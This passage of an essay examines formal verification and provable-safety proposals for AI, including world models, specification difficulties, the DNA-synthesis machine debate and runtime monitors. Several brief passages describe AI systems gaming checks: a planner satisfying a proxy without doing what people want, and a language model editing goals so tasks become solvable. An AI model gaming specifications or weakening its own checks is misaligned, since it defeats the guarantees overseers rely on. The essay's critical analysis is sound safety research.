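Dalrymple and colleagues don't assume that the world model is right. Suppose there are good reasons to think that it goes wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. If a proof covers *n* steps, the chance that the real system meets the specification is at least

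(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the four-step delivery has at least a 96% chance of going as the proof predicts. For 100 such deliveries in a row, that minimum falls to about 2%. This is one reason to verify a system for a limited period and then check it again before it continues. The value of *ε* has to come from experience with the model, not from the proof.

Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so they suggest modelling the possible behaviours without predicting which will happen. Nobody knows when staff will lock the ward door, so the model can allow for it being locked or unlocked at every step. No plan can then guarantee delivery to ward B, but a plan could still guarantee that the sample stays cold by having the robot return to the laboratory fridge before the ice melts.

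This is conservative over-approximation, which means the model permits everything that can happen and probably some things that can't. A proof about such a model also covers the real hospital, provided the model permits everything that actually happens there. But if the model permits too much, it may be impossible to prove any useful plan safe.

Another option is to keep several world models and require a guarantee that covers all of them. This helps if at least one of them is right about what matters, an assumption called realizability. If none includes melting ice, a plan that is safe in all of them can still ruin the sample. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about a related bound on harm by Bengio and others, treats realizability as an open research problem.

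During operation, a monitor with a fallback, as in ModelPlex, would guard against an inaccurate world model. The fallback has to be a working backup system, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, having people audit their parts, and writing conservative rules that are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. However, the specifications may all share a mistake, which is also a weakness of comparing independent formalizations.

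They also acknowledge that a specification may have to be very accurate. A rule often relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people want. A powerful planner may find the rare situations in which it can satisfy the proxy without doing what people want, so a specification that works for a weak system can fail for a strong one.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

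Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson also thought that even with such rules, data about the starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough to derive strong guarantees.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered that he agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. In his view, physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday events, and every branch of engineering has simplified models and design rules based on those laws. He also thought people worry too much about whether anyone can verify an arbitrary system, since engineers can design a system from the start so that its safety is provable.

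Others in that discussion objected that knowing the fundamental laws is a long way from deriving how water freezes, let alone how a person behaves. The point about starting conditions seems even stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues concede it in a footnote, where they say that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, the hospital robot can't work out from the laws of physics whether somebody froze the ice pack.

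Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to people who think the world is too complex to model. They worry most about AI systems that could carry out complicated plans reliably. If such a system can exist, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

I find this only partly convincing. A system that carries out a plan needs to predict only the events its plan depends on, while a safety proof needs a model of everything relevant that could go wrong, including side effects that make no difference to the plan. A robot could deliver samples perfectly for years without information about infections it spreads between wards. The system's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can read, so they would not help a human auditor.

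They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing library Hypothesis, is unconvinced. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that the framework hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

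He also objected that neural networks are far too big to verify, since even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters. Size matters less if the verifier checks the system's output. VAL can check a plan without analyzing the language model that wrote it, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify how the AI system works internally. The objection is stronger when a neural network controls a robot's motors directly, because there is no finished plan to check.

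### The DNA machine

Both sides of the argument about moving the problem use the example of DNA synthesis machines, which produce genetic material to order. Some people fear that a customer could order a dangerous virus. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines with provable safety limits. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that a machine would have to prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thought would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

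Omohundro has said that they never proposed this. In their design, the machine would make only sequences with a valid digital signature, for instance from a government database of safe sequences or a regulatory committee. The hardware would delete its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers would have to prove that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, a property that can be stated without referring to viruses or human bodies.

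The problem has moved to the committee, which can still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake. Moving it there seems to me a real improvement, because the members can take their time and consult experts, and an attacker can no longer get around them by hacking the machine.

The more ambitious reading does have some basis in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, though. One of the paper's examples is a "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether a given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The agent's world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to this proposal, even if it doesn't apply to the machine that checks signatures.

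Besides signature checks, Dalrymple and colleagues mention other narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a chip works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Translating a program from C into Rust is another good case, because the old program largely serves as the specification for the new one. The two sides disagree less about these cases than about how much of AI safety such cases cover.

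### Systems that nobody has specified

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, explains why narrow cases may be unusual. Formal verification has succeeded mainly with compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and the small cores of some operating systems. Their specifications are mathematically clean, easy to reason about and clearly bounded. The people involved agree on them, and the specifications change little when the system does. Galois considers verifying a system with this kind of specification "not difficult, merely expensive".

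Most systems are hard to specify formally. Galois spent several years trying to formalize PDF, even though it has a maintained standard and many working programs. Many PDF files break the standard. Programs try to open them anyway, because users blame the program when a file won't open, and each program repairs the mistakes in its own way. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as good or bad. Its finished specification matched neither what existing programs do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

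The essay also points out that people may not have decided what they want. When Galois asks clients whether some behaviour should be allowed, they often answer that they have never thought about the situation. Ann and Ben, the two nurses, each know what their sample needs, so a specification can be right or wrong about it. But suppose a visitor faints in the corridor and the robot could help by fetching a nurse, letting the sample get warm. The person who ordered the delivery may have no view on this until somebody asks. In that case, there is no intent to check the specification against, so whoever writes the rule has to decide what the robot should do.

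One of the main advantages Dalrymple and colleagues claim for their framework is that outside experts and regulators could discuss a concrete specification in public, which is impossible with an opaque AI system. Parties who don't trust each other could also agree on a specification and then rely on the proofs. This seems right for a narrow property. For example, Rust's compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust code is free of certain memory errors, and anyone who uses the language can learn what that guarantee covers without reading the program.

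A specification is easier to audit than the system only if it is much shorter or clearer. Some of Galois's clients have had a two-slide presentation as their specification, and others have had 7,000 pages of requirements. The slides are easy to read but leave most questions open, and few people could find a missing sentence in the 7,000 pages. Even when specifications were short, the adults in Siu and colleagues' experiment judged them correctly less than half the time.

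Harm is hard to specify for the same reasons. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that the proposal for the EU's AI Act referred to "harm" or "harmful" more than 29 times, although a suitable definition has proved difficult to find. Even someone who could measure the harm to each person would have to decide how to combine harms to different people. Safety engineers have traditionally considered only physical harm to people, property and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) describe growing pressure to include other harms from AI, such as the ways it can reinforce systemic harms. A proof that a robot never hits anyone would not address these other harms.

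### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Robin Young's *What is Harm?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system if the definition of harm lies outside that system's specification. Young presents this as a theorem, whereas Galois based its view on experience with clients. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) gives a short form of the theorem.

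Let *O* be the truth about whether something is harmful, and let *S* be the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the truth before seeing the verdict. The mutual information I(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young assumes that the concept is ambiguous or depends on context, so that H(*O*) is above zero, and that it is external to the specification. The conclusion is that

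I(*O*; *S*) < H(*O*)

A specification would therefore always leave some uncertainty about harm, however much data the system has. Young derives this from the externality of *O* and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory which implies that processing data about harm can't create information that the data didn't contain.

But the data processing inequality gives only "less than or equal to". By definition,

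I(*O*; *S*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *S*)

where H(*O* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known. Young's strict inequality holds exactly when this remainder is above zero, which is just another way of saying that the specification is incomplete.

A standard can be external to the robot without leaving a remainder. Suppose the laboratory decides which blood tests need chilled samples, and half of all samples need chilling, so H(*O*) is one bit. If every order names the test and the specification contains a copy of the laboratory's list, the verdict always settles whether the sample needs chilling. The mutual information is then also one bit, and the specification is complete for this purpose.

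Young could reply that harm isn't like chilling, because no list settles every case of harm. That is plausible, and the 1985 refrigerator example supports it. But the claim is then a premise about the concept of harm, which the mathematics only restates in bits. Young draws on philosophers such as Quine and Putnam for the intuition behind this premise, and the argument is only as strong as that intuition.

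The proposed measure of alignment, I(*O*; *S*) / H(*O*), is also flawed because it measures whether the robot's verdicts carry information about harm, not whether they prevent it. If the verdict is wrong for 10% of samples of each kind, the ratio is about 53%. But if it is wrong every time, so that the robot chills Ben's samples and leaves Ann's warm, the ratio is 100%, because anyone who knew this could work out the right answer by reversing the verdict.

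A system can be safe even if every specification of harm is incomplete. A robot that never moves faster than walking pace near people will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, so its rule matches harm poorly, but it errs on the side of caution. Young similarly recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that work whatever its software does, as a circuit breaker does. These limits are themselves short specifications of measurable quantities, which makes them close to the conservative rules that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Neither approach would keep a sample cold, however, unless somebody thought to include temperature.

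For safety, how much a specification must contain matters more than whether it can be complete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a lower limit on how much information about people's true preferences a safe objective must contain. The limit depends on the level of safety required and on how reliably a well-informed agent could bring about each outcome. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that people dislike one kind of injury would give no hint about another. Human preferences have far more structure than that, and a specification could use it, so the theorem may overstate how much information a safe objective needs in practice.

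### Proofs as one layer of protection

Much of the dispute goes away if nobody expects a proof to rule out every kind of failure. A proof that a program meets its specification rules out one class of error, mistakes in writing the program, which attackers often exploit. But attackers may also use a channel that the proof's model of the system leaves out, such as the electrical signals a chip gives off.

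This is still useful for AI safety, even when nobody can specify what a safe AI system is. People who supervise an AI system over a network depend on the connection's software, and its required behaviour is comparatively easy to state. Omohundro later described his own aim as protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. A proof could show that no outside message can overwrite the hospital robot's software, but the nurse would still have to worry about the cool box.

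Showing that a program is protected from others requires a model of the program and of what attackers can do. Showing that it does no damage to others is much harder, because that requires a model of everything the program might affect, including unknown faults in other people's computers that an innocent-looking request could trigger.

Both sides endorse several layers of protection. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a portfolio that includes both quick tests and ambitious proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and objects only to exaggerated claims. They differ over what the strongest layer can eventually achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues think model-based guarantees will probably be necessary for very capable systems, while Hatfield-Dodds expects that machine learning will still work better than verified software for some problems, and that those risks will need other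 methods.

He also warns that people can undo a restriction on how an AI system is used. If a developer releases a system that only gives advice, someone can put it in a loop that prompts it for the best next action and carries that action out. A proof about the original system would not cover this new use. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people everywhere adopt them.

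### AI systems that write their own specifications

If experts have to write every world model and specification by hand, the framework will remain limited to a few systems. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI can do much of this work. It could propose specifications, criticize them, or find situations that satisfy one candidate specification but violate another. The last use seems the most promising, because the nurse could then judge deliveries instead of formulas.

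They also make a riskier suggestion, for training an AI system to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one. If a prover can prove the translated statement, and the statement helps prove others in the way the original did, the system may treat the translation as correct and learn from it. This may work well in mathematics, since a mistranslated theorem is often false or useless. In planning, success in the next step can be much weaker evidence that the translation is correct, as GPT-4o showed on Planetarium by producing files that were solvable but wrong.

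Galois expects AI to make proofs easier to produce, and expects people to then quickly verify the compilers and get stuck on everything else, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." That is true when nobody has decided what they want, but an AI system can help people notice that they have a decision to make, and it can translate an explicit request more accurately than it could two years ago.

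Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, goes further and proposes agents that learn their world model, verify it and revise it as they work. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its example is a robot that must deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting anyone. The robot learns a simplified model from experience and estimates how reliable each part is. If it has rarely used a shortcut, its model may predict that the way is clear because no forklift happened to pass. The verifier should then mark the route as uncertified instead of relying on the prediction.

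The robot would also keep a set of models that all fit its experience, and adopt a new behaviour only if the verifier could certify an improvement in every one of them. This approach addresses Dickson's complaint more directly than a fixed model could, because the robot measures how well its model fits and can collect more data where the fit is poor.

In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would propose specifications, write a program that serves as the world model, and revise both after the verifier returned counterexamples. In Delgrange's example, when a corridor is blocked, the language model refines the specification and generates a new program so that the robot can find another way.

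A blocked corridor, however, changes what the robot can do but not what people want it to do. Updating the map is harmless, but allowing edits to the specification creates the same risk as the repair loops for problem files, where a language model can make a task solvable by changing the goal.

Delgrange acknowledges that errors can grow if the specification drifts, and calls for stable and efficient detection of inconsistencies. Such detection would not catch a missing requirement. He also suggests rewarding the language model in training whenever verification succeeds, but that could make the drift worse, because a specification with fewer requirements is easier to satisfy.
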